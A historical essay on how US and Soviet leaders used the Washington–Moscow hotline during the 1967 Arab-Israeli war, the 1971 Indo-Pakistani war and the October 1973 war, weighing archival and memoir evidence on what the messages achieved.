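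Kosygin wrote to Johnson again at 6:07 p.m., more than seven hours after Moscow received Johnson's message. Accounts of what he wanted differ. Simon and Simon describe a short note telling Johnson that Moscow accepted the agreement, which he already knew. They wonder whether Kosygin assumed that American communications were as slow as his own, or wanted to stress how much the agreement mattered. Ambassador Thompson told Davis in 1968 that Fedorenko had agreed "to a resolution Kosygin now wanted to get away from". Some officials with Thompson in the Situation Room expected Fedorenko to get into trouble for it. Shevchenko's account makes this less likely, since Gromyko's orders had allowed for a simple ceasefire.

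Johnson's advisers discussed whether to return to the morning's offer and decided to make use of the Security Council resolution adopted in New York. That evening Johnson told Kosygin that their ambassadors had agreed on a very short resolution "as a first step" and that the Council had adopted it. Thompson recalled that the purpose was to secure the ceasefire.

Thompson thought that earlier in the day the Americans would probably have accepted the formula that included a withdrawal. Davis recorded him as saying, "The Russians suffered from a communications problem." How much the Arab states lost by this is uncertain, since Israel did not comply even with the simple ceasefire until it had finished its campaign. But the fast link between the leaders did little for the negotiation, because the Soviet ambassador had to wait overnight for instructions. The ambassadors had already settled the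 question by the time Kosygin replied.

### The charge that American aircraft had taken part

Johnson had also complained in his morning message that Egypt was claiming aircraft from American carriers had joined the attacks on it, and that the Soviet press and radio were describing the United States as a participant in the aggression. Crowds were attacking American missions in Arab cities. He called the Egyptian claim wholly false and asked Kosygin to tell Cairo so, adding "you know where our carriers are".

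The Soviets could check Johnson's assurance about the American carriers for themselves. Their ships had been following the carriers in the Mediterranean constantly since 2 June. According to a telegram from the Sixth Fleet, the American naval force there, the Soviet ships could confirm that the carriers had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel.

American diplomats had made the same complaint through regular channels with little success. Kuznetsov had told one of them only that not everything in the newspaper *Izvestia* was the official Soviet position. After Johnson's message, Soviet officials asked their ships in the Mediterranean whether American aircraft had taken part. The ships reported that none had, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet media. Simon and Simon conclude that Moscow took the complaint more seriously because it came over the hotline. The sequence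 of events supports this, but Johnson had also offered a new and easily checked argument, and either the channel or the argument might have prompted the inquiry.

Kosygin had never believed the charge, but the message got him to have the facts checked and, it seems, to stop Soviet newspapers and broadcasters from repeating the false claim. He did not tell Johnson the result. American diplomats therefore kept rebutting the accusation at the UN and in Moscow, and on 7 June Johnson complained again that it had led to mob attacks and caused seven Arab countries to break off relations with the United States.

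Johnson learned something of what Moscow believed from American intelligence rather than the hotline. On 8 June Rostow forwarded a report, still partly censored in the FRUS volume, which indicated that the Soviets were watching American and British forces closely and knew that American and British aircraft had not taken part in the fighting. Rostow also inferred from it that Kosygin had reluctantly considered sending more aircraft to Egypt on 6 June and was hoping that a ceasefire would spare him the decision. If Rostow was right, Kosygin's talk of a ceasefire that day was at least partly sincere.

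Nasser repeated the charge that American aircraft had helped Israel on 9 June. The next day Johnson asked Kosygin to state publicly what the Soviet government knew about it, but Kosygin's reply did not mention the subject. Kosygin was willing to stop the Soviet press from spreading the charge, but not to contradict his ally Nasser in public just after Egypt had lost the war.

### The USS *Liberty*, 8 June

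The *Liberty* was an American intelligence ship, which official messages described as an auxiliary. On the morning of 8 June, Washington time, Israeli aircraft attacked it off the Egyptian coast, and Israeli torpedo boats then torpedoed it. The Americans did not at first know who was responsible. Vice Admiral Martin ordered the carriers *America* and *Saratoga* to send eight armed attack aircraft with fighter cover to defend the ship.

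These aircraft would be flying towards Egypt two days after Egypt had accused American carrier planes of bombing it. Soviet crews watching the carriers would see the planes take off without knowing their orders. Moscow or Cairo might have mistaken the flight for the American intervention that Egyptian radio had been describing.

American officials first warned Moscow by telephone. At 10:15 a.m. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, called the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington to say that eight aircraft from the *Saratoga* were going to investigate an attack on an American ship, and to stress that they had no other purpose. At 10:45 the Pentagon learned that Israel had admitted attacking the ship by mistake and had apologised. Kohler called again at 11:00 to pass this on.

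Johnson's hotline message left at 11:17 and reached Moscow seven minutes later. He wrote that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the *Liberty* in error, and that the *Saratoga* had instructions to send aircraft to investigate. He said investigation was "the sole purpose of this flight" and hoped Kosygin would make sure the "proper parties" knew this. He added that the chargé already had this information, but Kosygin should have it urgently.

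Kosygin replied at 12:20 p.m. that he had received the message and had immediately sent it on to Nasser. He wrote of a "Liberty Type Ship", apparently mistaking the ship's name for a class of vessel. Kohler corrected this when he telephoned the chargé to thank him.

Kohler had telephoned the Soviet chargé an hour before the hotline message left. But according to Simon and Simon, Kosygin first learned of the incident from the hotline, because the chargé still had to report the call. The hotline was faster at reaching the person who could instruct Soviet forces and speak to Nasser.

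Johnson's explanation was less exact than it appears. Martin's orders, sent at 9:39 a.m., declared the attackers hostile and authorised his pilots to destroy them if necessary, but not to pursue them towards land. The aircraft were going to defend the ship, and four of the eight were to come from the *America*. At 10:40, more than half an hour before Johnson's message left, Martin ordered the strikes recalled. By then the Israelis had identified themselves and there was no enemy to fight, so the message was broadly true, but the aircraft it described were already on their way back when Moscow read it.

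Crews on Soviet ships could check part of Johnson's message by watching aircraft leave the carriers and return without attacking anyone, but they could not tell what the pilots were allowed to do. A false statement would have been risky for Johnson because an American attack on Egypt would have exposed it within the hour.

American officials were pleased with the exchange. Rostow told Johnson that afternoon that one reason for having the link was "to avoid misinterpretation of military moves and incidents during an intense crisis". Thompson called it a very successful use of the hotline and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. Kosygin's actions are better evidence that the message reassured Moscow, because he found the explanation credible enough to send to Nasser and told Johnson that he had done so. The exchange does not show that the hotline stopped an escalation, since no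 known document shows Moscow preparing to respond to the aircraft, and the recall had removed most of the danger anyway.

Johnson and Kosygin still disagreed about the war after this exchange, but they could cooperate over the *Liberty* because the incident did not bear on that dispute. That same morning Kosygin had written that Israel was seizing territory in defiance of the Security Council and that there could be no peace until it withdrew. At 12:01 p.m. Johnson answered that the United States had pressed all sides to stop fighting but probably could not persuade them alone.

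### The threat over Syria, 10 June

On 9 June Israel invaded Syria and advanced across the Golan Heights. The Soviet leaders' tone hardened, and Thompson thought they cared more about Syria than about Egypt. That day the Soviet Union and its allies announced that they would do everything necessary to help the Arab countries if Israel did not stop and withdraw. An Israeli diplomat at the UN remarked that the Soviets seemed to want statements on record before taking some unspecified action. Early on 10 June Moscow broke off diplomatic relations with Israel, and about two hours later Kosygin wrote to Johnson.

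The State Department's notes give the times of the six messages that followed.

| Washington time | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Threatens action, "including military", if Israel does not stop |
| 9:39 | Johnson | Reports Israeli assurances; hopes Moscow is pressing Syria |
| 9:44 | Kosygin | Replies that Israel is still advancing towards Damascus |
| 10:58 | Johnson | Reports further pressure on Israel; asks whether Moscow has pressed Syria |
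| 11:31 | Kosygin | Confirms contact with Damascus; turns to Israeli withdrawal |
| 11:58 | Johnson | Notes that the fighting is ending |

In his first message, Kosygin wrote that Israel had ignored the Security Council and that a "very crucial moment" had arrived. He warned that if the fighting did not stop in the next few hours, the Soviet Union would take an "independent decision", which might lead the superpowers to clash and cause "a grave catastrophe". He proposed that Johnson demand that Israel halt unconditionally. The Soviet Union would make the same demand and warn Israel that otherwise "necessary actions will be taken, including military". He ended by asking for Johnson's views.

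Kosygin therefore aimed the military threat at Israel, but he made clear that he expected it to involve the United States. He also told Johnson what he could do about it and gave him a few hours to act.

Johnson met his advisers in the Situation Room from 8:57 to 11:55. In Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* (1968), Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, recalled that for the first couple of hours they spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting. They disagreed about whether Moscow meant to send forces or was testing Washington. Some worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down. Thompson wondered whether the Soviets suspected the Americans of wanting to bring down the Syrian government. They mostly discussed what was happening in Syria. The United States no longer had an embassy there, so Helms tried to find out through friendly countries with diplomats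 in Damascus. The officials suspected that the Israelis were pushing ahead, as Kosygin claimed.

Johnson replied with information and made no threat of his own. He wrote that Rusk had sent Israel a very urgent message the night before and that Israel had promised at 3 a.m. to achieve a ceasefire. The American ambassador there had just reported that the Israelis believed the firing had stopped. Johnson had no way to reach the Syrians and hoped that Kosygin was making similar appeals to them.

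Kosygin's next message left five minutes after Johnson's, so he had either answered as the text came off the printer or prepared most of his reply beforehand. He wrote that Johnson's information was wrong, that the Soviets were in constant contact with Damascus, and that Israel was attacking towards the city with aircraft, artillery and tanks. He called the matter urgent and asked Johnson to do everything possible, but did not repeat the threat of military action.

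This put Johnson in a difficult position, because the reassurances he had sent over the hotline relied on what Israel had told him, which he could not verify. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, had left the Situation Room to press the Israelis, and he met their ambassador at 10 a.m. Katzenbach said that an effective ceasefire had to come without delay, and asked whether the report that the fighting had ended was correct. According to the note of the meeting, he added that "it had better be or our credibility with the Russians would suffer." The ambassador replied that Israel was not moving on Damascus and did not intend to, and that its troops were taking high ground from which the Syrians had been shelling Israeli settlements.

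In his second answer, Johnson reported this renewed pressure and the "categorical assurances" about Damascus, and asked Kosygin to confirm that he had used his own influence with the Syrians. While drafting the message, Johnson's advisers learned from a televised Security Council session that Israel had agreed to whatever ceasefire arrangements the UN observers suggested, and that it regarded the ceasefire as already in effect. Bundy added a paragraph about this.

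At 11:31 Kosygin replied that his government had just contacted Damascus on his instructions, and that the Syrians reported Israeli troops still attacking near Kuneitra, the main town on the Golan Heights. He added that if the fighting ended that day, the next step would be for Israel to leave the territory it had occupied (Israel kept the Golan Heights), and that he wanted to stay in contact about this. Johnson answered that military action appeared to be ending and that he hoped for a lasting peace.

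### Whether the fleet order affected Moscow

The Americans also prepared a response that Johnson did not mention in his messages. While he was out of the room, McNamara asked whether they should turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Thompson and Helms said yes. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines were following the fleet and would immediately report that it had stopped circling and was heading east. When Johnson returned, he told McNamara to go ahead, and McNamara gave the order over a secure telephone.

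The order was a signal. Johnson could keep his words calm and rely on Soviet submarine crews to report the fleet's movement to Moscow. The fleet also had instructions not to tell the press why it was moving, so the signal would have reached Soviet commanders without forcing Kosygin to respond publicly.

Some historians, including Michael Oren and Michael Bar-Zohar, credit the fleet with making the Soviets back down. Simon and Simon reject this, citing Ginor and Remez, who found that the operational orders went out too late to matter.

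The documents support doubts that the American carriers' move influenced Kosygin's last message. The written order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff is timed at 11:22 a.m., nine minutes before that message. For Kosygin to take the move into account, the carriers would have had to receive the order and turn, and the submarines would have had to notice and report it, within those nine minutes. The order also told the carriers to proceed at "moderate speed" towards a point about 200 kilometres off the Israeli coast, and described the move as precautionary. By then Kosygin had already dropped the military threat from his second message, and Israel had told the Security Council that it regarded the ceasefire as in effect.

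The timing is somewhat uncertain, because McNamara telephoned his instructions before anyone wrote them down, and Helms did not say when. If the call led someone to alert the fleet by voice much earlier in the morning, Soviet submarines might have noticed sooner. Helms's account is good evidence of what the Americans meant to convey, but it does not show that Moscow received the message in time. Showing that the fleet changed Kosygin's mind would take a Soviet report of the movement from that morning, and nobody has produced one.

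### Whether the threat was real, and whether it worked

Revisionists believe that Moscow had revived plans to intervene after Israel attacked Syria. The traditional explanation is that hardliners in the Politburo dropped their demand for intervention in return for breaking diplomatic relations with Israel. Simon and Simon, following Ginor and Remez, point out that this doesn't fit the order of events, because the break came before the threat. Shevchenko wrote that the Soviet Union was unwilling to risk a military confrontation with the United States in the region, which suggests the threat was a bluff. But he was in New York and may not have known what the Politburo was considering.

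On 10 June Sedov had instructions to find out informally from Garthoff what the Americans would do if the Soviet Union intervened. This suggests that the Soviets had not decided whether to intervene, although a government that was bluffing might also have asked, to learn whether the bluff was working. Kosygin sent his threat before he had the answer, and he and Johnson had finished their exchange by the time Sedov and Garthoff met for lunch. Simon and Simon use this as an example of leaders moving faster than their informants, since an angry reply from Johnson would have reached Moscow before Sedov's report.

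The threat probably increased the pressure on Israel. Soon after the message arrived, Katzenbach left the Situation Room to call in the Israeli ambassador, and he mentioned Soviet "saber rattling" to him. But Rusk had sent his urgent message to Israel the previous night, and before dawn the Israeli foreign minister had promised that his country would soon stop and told the American ambassador that it had no intention of going on to Damascus. Kosygin was therefore demanding something Washington already wanted and Israel had largely accepted. At most, he seems to have hastened the end of the fighting by some hours. Thompson recalled that nobody in the meeting had suggested letting the Israelis take Damascus, which they clearly could have done, though some senior American officials later asked whether that would have been better.

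Johnson's restraint may have mattered as much. He could have answered the Soviet threat with one of his own, and Thompson concluded from the crisis that it was important for the president to keep his cool. Kosygin had also asked for Johnson's views, which made restraint easier because Johnson could respond to that request and ignore the threat.

### Glassboro

Johnson and Kosygin met two weeks later, from 23 to 25 June, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and mentioned the hotline repeatedly. Johnson praised Kosygin for starting the correspondence and told him that they had "managed to alleviate the situation" as a result. Both leaders had reason to be polite at a summit, so their compliments are weak evidence of what the messages had achieved.

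When Johnson suggested that they meet every year, Kosygin replied that there was no need, because Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk, not only in a crisis. Simon and Simon take this to mean that Moscow regarded the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many. That would also explain why Kosygin had used it so freely in June, both for a notice that Johnson did not need and for a threat of war. But Kosygin may only have been politely declining annual summits, and neither leader took up the suggestion of regular use. The hotline was next used in a crisis four years later.

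## Pressure on Moscow in the Indo-Pakistani war, December 1971

President Richard Nixon first used the hotline on 12 December 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan, to press the Soviet leaders to restrain India. He had already made the same demand by letter, through the Soviet embassy and in person to a visiting Soviet minister. By then the embassy was no slower than the hotline, so he must have had a reason other than speed for using it.

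### Why a war over East Pakistan involved the superpowers

In 1971 Pakistan had two halves, separated by more than a thousand miles of Indian territory. After the Bengali leader Mujibur Rahman won the election of December 1970, Pakistan's president, General Yahya Khan, sent the army to crush the independence movement in the eastern half. Millions of refugees fled to India, which trained and supplied Bengali guerrillas. Indian troops entered East Pakistan in late November, and on 3 December Pakistan bombed Indian airbases.

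The Soviet Union armed India and had signed a treaty of friendship with it in August. The United States backed Pakistan, partly because Yahya had helped arrange a secret visit to China in July by Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Nixon planned to go to China himself, and Kissinger feared that the Chinese would lose interest in the United States if it stood by while India destroyed an American ally.

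Nixon and Kissinger did not expect to save East Pakistan. In extracts from his memoir *White House Years*, reprinted by Punjab Punch (2021), Kissinger recalls telling officials on 4 December that "everyone knows we will end up with Indian occupation of East Pakistan." He and Nixon worried that India would then turn its army on West Pakistan.

### Five messages in five days

Nixon and Kissinger sent most of their warnings through a confidential back channel that bypassed the foreign ministries and normally ran from Kissinger to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Dobrynin was in Moscow that month, so Kissinger dealt with his deputy, Yuly Vorontsov. On 5 December Kissinger told Vorontsov that relations between their countries had reached a "watershed", according to an editorial note by the Office of the Historian. On 9 December Nixon met the visiting Soviet agriculture minister, Vladimir Matskevich,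 and warned him that the superpowers would end up confronting each other if India kept fighting.

The next morning Kissinger handed Vorontsov a letter from Nixon to Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader. *Superpower Relations, Backchannels, and the Subcontinent* (Nichter and Moss 2010), a study based on Nixon's secret tape recordings, quotes its main demand, an immediate ceasefire in the west. Without one, Nixon would conclude that India was attacking "the whole of Pakistan, a friendly country toward which we have obligations." To support the warning, Kissinger let Vorontsov copy a note from November 1962 in which the Kennedy administration had promised to help Pakistan if India attacked it. Kissinger called the note a secret protocol, but it was only a written assurance, according to an account on the website Weapons and Warfare that appears to come from Srinath Raghavan's history *1971*.

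Only two of the five main messages that followed between 10 and 14 December went over the hotline.

| Washington time | Message | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December, morning | Nixon demands a ceasefire in the west | Kissinger hands a letter to Vorontsov |
| 12 December, morning | Moscow's interim reply: India will not attack West Pakistan | Vorontsov telephones Kissinger |
| 12 December, 11:30 a.m. | Nixon says that time is running out | Hotline |
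| 13 December, 5 a.m. | Moscow says that it is still consulting India | Hotline |
| 14 December, 3 a.m. | Moscow passes on "firm assurances" from India | Vorontsov delivers a paper to Haig |

The National Security Archive calls the letter of 10 December a hotline message as well. This is probably a mistake, since Kissinger delivered the letter by hand and wrote in his memoir that the Nixon administration first used the hotline on 12 December.

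Kissinger and his deputy, Alexander Haig, drafted the hotline message. The Office of the Historian published the text as *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*. Nixon wrote that he had just received the interim reply, but that India's assurances "still lack any concreteness". He said he had waited 72 hours for an answer to what he had told Matskevich and Vorontsov, and had then begun "certain moves" in the United Nations Security Council that he could no longer reverse. He was still prepared to proceed on the terms of his letter of 10 December, but added that time was short if they were to avoid "consequences neither of us want".

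Some of this was exaggerated. Nixon had met Matskevich at 4 p.m. on 9 December, so he had waited about 67 hours. The moves in the Security Council were also very recent. In a conversation that ended at 9:42 that morning, Kissinger was still telling Nixon they would instruct the State Department to return to the Council.

Apart from the complaint about India's assurances and the news about the Council, the message repeated what Moscow had already heard. Nixon also used the hotline to ask Brezhnev to reply by another route, proposing that the two sides continue to consult "through established confidential channels", meaning the back channel.

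### Urgency and a public record

Nixon's recording system captured the discussion in which he and Kissinger chose the hotline. Outlook India's *India Will Stand Before The Whole World As A Naked Aggressor* (2021) reproduces the State Department's transcript. When Kissinger suggested sending Brezhnev something on the hotline, Nixon asked what the disadvantage would be. He worried that they might look too anxious, and that a Soviet government about to accept his terms might then hold out. He also asked what the advantage would be, and whether the hotline would make the matter more urgent to the Russians. Kissinger first replied that it would give them a public record. Nixon said the public record didn't bother him, but that it was good if the hotline made the matter more urgent, and Kissinger agreed that it did.

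Records of a leader weighing the hotline as a signal before he uses it are rare. Neither man mentioned speed. In his memoir, excerpted in Time, Kissinger wrote that the hotline worked more slowly than the Soviet embassy's communications, but that it "conferred a sense of urgency and might speed up Soviet decisions." On 10 December Vorontsov had told him that the copied note would be on Brezhnev's desk within an hour.

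Kissinger expected that the hotline message might become public, so he wanted it to sound conciliatory. He advised against saying that the United States was ready for a simple ceasefire, in case Moscow published the offer. He also told Nixon that they could tell the State Department about the message. They were keeping much of their other business with Moscow from the department, so in this respect the hotline was less secret than their other channel.

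The hotline message could also show China that Washington was trying to help Pakistan. Nixon and Kissinger agreed that their plan for the day, which also included a public statement condemning India, would help them with China. Five days later the White House sent Beijing a summary of what it had done for Pakistan since 12 December. The summary, published by the Office of the Historian as *Message From the Government of the United States*, listed the use of the hotline first.

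The message was originally meant to ask for a reply, but an interim one arrived before it was sent. In the Oval Office, Nixon had reassured himself that "all we're doing is asking for a reply." After Vorontsov telephoned with the interim reply, the Americans rewrote their message to acknowledge it and sent it anyway. If they had only wanted an answer, they could have waited for the fuller one that Vorontsov promised would come shortly, or pressed him for it by telephone.

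### The message from China

Kissinger's memoir gets part of that morning's sequence wrong. He wrote that just after they sent the hotline message, they learned that Huang Hua, China's ambassador to the United Nations, urgently wanted a meeting. They guessed that China was about to help Pakistan militarily. On the tape, Haig brings in this news during the Oval Office conversation, about two hours before the message went out. Nixon says it makes the hotline more urgent, and Kissinger says they now have to strengthen the message to Brezhnev.

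The correct order helps to explain the text. Earlier in the conversation, Kissinger had wanted to tell Brezhnev that there was still time to go to the Security Council together. The final version said instead that Nixon's moves there were irreversible, and ended with the warning about consequences. Kissinger also wanted to act quickly so that, if China moved, the United States would already have taken a position and would not seem to be following China. Brezhnev could not have known any of this from the message, which did not mention China.

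In the same conversation, Nixon imagined using the hotline for something closer to its original purpose. He and Kissinger discussed what they would do if China attacked India and the Soviet Union then threatened China. Kissinger thought the United States would have to stand by the Chinese. Nixon asked whether that meant using nuclear weapons. He later answered that in reality they would use the hotline to ask the Soviets, "now what goes on here?" Kissinger replied that they would have to put American forces on alert.

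China did not intervene in the war. CIA analysts had already concluded that it was not prepared for major and sustained fighting, although it could harass Indian border posts. According to *A Distorted View*, an Indian editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, the Himalayan passes were frozen by early December.

### Moscow's answer

The Soviet leaders took seventeen and a half hours to answer over the hotline. In *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, published by the Office of the Historian, they said they had examined Nixon's message, were clarifying "all the circumstances in India" and would report the results without delay. Haig forwarded the text to Kissinger, who was with Nixon in the Azores for a meeting with the French president, and commented, "Obviously we are still in a holding pattern."

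The substantive answer came 22 hours later, when Vorontsov brought Haig a message handwritten in English, also published by the Office of the Historian. The Soviet leaders passed on "firm assurances" that India had no plans to seize West Pakistani territory. They rejected Nixon's complaint that India's intentions were unclear, saying they had already described those intentions on 12 December. They also objected to "demonstrative movements of naval forces". Nixon had ordered ships led by the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* towards the Bay of Bengal, and Kissinger later wrote that one purpose was to reinforce the hotline message.

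The hotline message does not seem to have hurried Moscow. On 10 June 1967 Kosygin and Johnson had exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, but in December 1971 Nixon waited almost 40 hours for a real answer. On 14 December Haig complained to Vorontsov about the delay. According to Haig's memorandum of the meeting, he said the delay was hard to explain unless Moscow wanted the fighting to decide the issue.

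Haig may have been partly right. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, had sent her adviser D. P. Dhar to Moscow on 11 December. According to the account on Weapons and Warfare, Kosygin, the Soviet premier, was "shaking like a leaf" when they met and told Dhar, "You must finish fast." Kosygin was clearly afraid of a wider war, but he wanted India to win quickly rather than stop at once. The Soviet leaders also had to consult the Indian government, which they did not control, and that takes time over any channel.

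Using the hotline may have made Nixon's demand seem more serious in Moscow, but Moscow had apparently taken his earlier warnings seriously already. On 10 December Kissinger told Nixon that Vorontsov had said to him, "We got the message from the President loud and clear yesterday." Vorontsov added informally that officials in Moscow must be working through the night. Kissinger may have embellished the story to please Nixon, but if it is accurate, Moscow understood the urgency two days before he and Nixon used the hotline.

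The Americans got the detail they wanted from conversations with Vorontsov. They feared that India's promise about West Pakistan might not cover Azad Kashmir, the Pakistani-held part of the disputed region of Kashmir. On 14 December Vorontsov told Haig that, as he personally understood it, the promise meant an exact return to the old lines. The next day he told Kissinger that the Soviet Union would guarantee that India would not attack in the west or in Kashmir. According to Kissinger's record of the meeting, Vorontsov said Moscow could not state this publicly because India was "not a client state" and Moscow would seem to be speaking for it.

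### Whether American pressure saved West Pakistan

On 16 December the Pakistani forces in the east surrendered at Dacca, now Dhaka, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. India then announced a ceasefire in the west, and the fighting ended the next day. In a memoir passage that Nichter and Moss quote, Kissinger called India's restraint "a reluctant decision resulting from Soviet pressure" and said that this pressure had grown out of American insistence. He mentioned the movement of the fleet and Nixon's willingness to risk the Moscow summit planned for 1972, but not the hotline.

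This claim is true only if India intended to attack West Pakistan. Kissinger based his belief that it did mainly on an intelligence report of 6 or 7 December about what Gandhi had told her colleagues. According to the report, India would accept no ceasefire until it had liberated Bangladesh. It would then take the southern part of Azad Kashmir and keep fighting until it had destroyed Pakistan's army and air force. Kissinger wrote that he had never had reason to doubt the source. He also told Nixon that the Indian foreign minister had refused to rule out territorial ambitions and spoken of "minor rectifications", which Kissinger took to mean Kashmir.

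Other American officials were doubtful at the time. General John Ryan of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still expected India to fight a holding action in the west, and pointed out that India would need a long time to move all its divisions there. Joseph Sisco of the State Department doubted that India had such an aim but did not rule it out. Later intelligence from the same source indicated that Gandhi, unlike some of her colleagues, did not want to attack Azad Kashmir or West Pakistan. Bisaria writes that the White House had relied on "random CIA reports" that suited its preconceptions about Gandhi and Yahya.

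Kissinger's account of the timetable also changed. According to The Washington Post (1979), he wrote in his memoir that India would have attacked West Pakistan by 16 December. On 12 December, he had told Nixon that they had about a week because the Indians could not move their armies that fast.

India's ceasefire fits either explanation, since the government would have stopped after winning in the east whether it had never planned to conquer West Pakistan or had given up such a plan under Soviet pressure. The later intelligence also allows for an intermediate explanation, in which Soviet advice helped Gandhi overrule colleagues who wanted to keep fighting.

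There is better evidence that American pressure affected Moscow. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet government began to press India as soon as it learned what Nixon and Kissinger had told Matskevich and Vorontsov. By 11 December Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, was on his way to Delhi, and Dhar had left for Moscow with a letter in which Gandhi denied any wish to destroy Pakistan. These events and the first Soviet assurance about West Pakistan came before the hotline message, so the message cannot have caused them and at most helped to maintain pressure that was already working.

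Nixon's warnings, which were meant to protect West Pakistan, may also have hastened the defeat of its army in the east. According to the same account, the threat of American intervention and Moscow's nervousness helped convince Indian leaders that they needed a decisive victory, including the capture of Dacca, which had not been a firm objective before. Indian paratroopers landed at Tangail, north-west of the city, on the afternoon of 11 December.

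Nichter and Moss take a position midway between Kissinger and his critics. They think Kissinger and Nixon sincerely believed India would attack West Pakistan, and that their steady contact with Moscow made their policy less reckless than critics have claimed. But they conclude that the leaders of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh did more to decide the outcome than anyone in Washington or Moscow. They also say that without the records of the Indian cabinet and the Politburo, nobody can settle whether Soviet pressure changed India's plans.

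## Complaints over a broken ceasefire in the October 1973 war

Brezhnev and Nixon sent each other 30 messages in October 1973, while Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria. Simon and Simon count eight that went over the hotline, five on 23 October and three on 26–27 October. Brezhnev began both exchanges to complain that Israel was still fighting after a ceasefire, much as Kosygin had complained to Johnson in June 1967. On the night of 24 October, between the two exchanges, Brezhnev sent the most dangerous message of the war, a threat to act alone in Egypt. It almost certainly reached Washington through the Soviet embassy, although some accounts call it a hotline message.

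### The war and the Moscow agreement

Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, to win back land that Israel had taken in 1967. Soviet leaders had advised against the attack because they expected it to fail. Once the war began, both superpowers airlifted weapons to their clients. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai and held their ground at first, but on 16 October Israeli troops crossed the canal in the other direction and threatened to cut off the Egyptian Third Army on the eastern bank.

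Brezhnev then invited Kissinger to Moscow. Kissinger was now secretary of state as well as national security adviser, and Nixon gave him full authority to negotiate. On 21 October the two sides settled the terms of a ceasefire within four hours, according to the Nixon Foundation (2014). The Security Council adopted the terms the next day as Resolution 338, which called for an end to the fighting and then peace talks.

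Nixon had wanted the superpowers to go beyond a ceasefire and enforce a peace settlement together. He instructed Kissinger to arrange this, but Kissinger refused, according to *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified documents. Brezhnev was therefore dealing with a president whose secretary of state did not always do what he asked.

### Why neither leader used the hotline for seventeen days

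When the Americans learned on 6 October that an Arab attack was imminent, Kissinger asked Dobrynin what he knew. He suggested that the ambassador contact Moscow over the hotline to prove that he had nothing to hide. Dobrynin instead telephoned Moscow through the White House switchboard. Simon and Simon think he was respecting the rule that only leaders used the hotline. He may also have preferred a conversation to typing a message and waiting for a reply.

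For the next two weeks the leaders wrote to each other often, but through the embassy. Of the 30 messages that month, 22 went through regular channels, ten as letters and twelve as oral messages that a diplomat read out or paraphrased. On 18 October, Dobrynin contacted Kissinger to pass on a message from Brezhnev to the president, as he noted in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1973). On 20 October, while Dobrynin was in Moscow for the talks, a colleague took Brezhnev's next letter to Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, at the White House, according to the embassy's account in Dobrynin's journal, *Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973).

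Simon and Simon attribute the hotline's silence to the trust that Nixon and Brezhnev had built up in 55 earlier messages and two summits. That may be part of the reason, but by then the embassy was also faster than the hotline, and both men were used to it. Neither had much reason to add urgency by changing channels. Washington expected Israel to win and was in no hurry to stop the war. Brezhnev wanted a quick end to it after mid-October, but he soon had Kissinger in Moscow.

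### Two promises on 23 October

Israel kept fighting after the ceasefire was due to begin, and on 23 October Brezhnev sent Nixon a message over the hotline. The first copy of the message, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), reached the Americans at 12:36 p.m. Washington time. Brezhnev said the Soviet leaders were shocked and wrote, "Why this treachery was allowed by Israel is more obvious to you." He proposed that the two governments take "the most decisive measures" to stop the violations. He vouched for Egypt and Syria and asked for a quick answer.

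Brezhnev did not say why he had chosen the hotline. He more likely wanted to show how serious the matter was than to get around Dobrynin's absence. Dobrynin may still have been on his way back from Moscow, but the embassy had delivered a letter without him three days earlier.

Nixon replied at 1:10 p.m., 34 minutes after the message arrived. According to the State Department's summary, he wrote that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire. He promised to insist that Israel respect it and hoped that Moscow would speak to Cairo in the same way. Simon and Simon write that Nixon took full responsibility for Israel's actions, but omit that he blamed Egypt. The next day, Brezhnev recalled a narrower promise, to take full responsibility for Israel's side of the ceasefire.

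In a second hotline message, Nixon agreed to another Security Council resolution, although he had reservations about parts of the text. The Council adopted it the same day. Brezhnev's reply and the memoir of Viktor Israelyan, a Soviet official who attended the Politburo's discussions during the war, both suggest that Brezhnev was satisfied for the moment. Simon and Simon conclude from these sources that Nixon's messages seemed to remove Brezhnev's doubts about Nixon's intentions. The two leaders then went back to their usual channels.

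The hotline helped produce a resolution within hours, and some Soviet evidence suggests that it reassured Brezhnev. But Israeli forces were attacking again by the next morning.

### What Kissinger was telling Israel

Brezhnev suspected that the Americans had allowed Israel to keep fighting, and he was largely right. After leaving Moscow, Kissinger had stopped in Tel Aviv and told the Israelis that the United States would not object if their army kept advancing while he flew home, according to the Office of the Historian's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. Burr calls this a "virtual green light". Kissinger later said that he might have given the wrong impression without meaning to, and that Israel had gone much further than he expected.

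Kissinger's conduct on 23 October is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Quandt 2023), by William Quandt, who ran the Middle East office of the National Security Council staff during the war, describes a cable from that day in which the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, reported on a meeting with Kissinger. They met at 3 p.m., less than two hours after Nixon had promised Brezhnev to insist on the ceasefire. According to Dinitz, Kissinger said that the United States would not press Israel to return to the lines of 22 October. He also supported Israel's progress on the ground and said that he would be fired if anyone knew how closely they were working together.

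Dinitz may have made Kissinger sound friendlier than he was, since ambassadors like to report good news. But if the cable is roughly accurate, Nixon's promise was already losing its value that afternoon. Quandt infers from the remark about being fired that Nixon did not know what Kissinger was saying and would not have approved.

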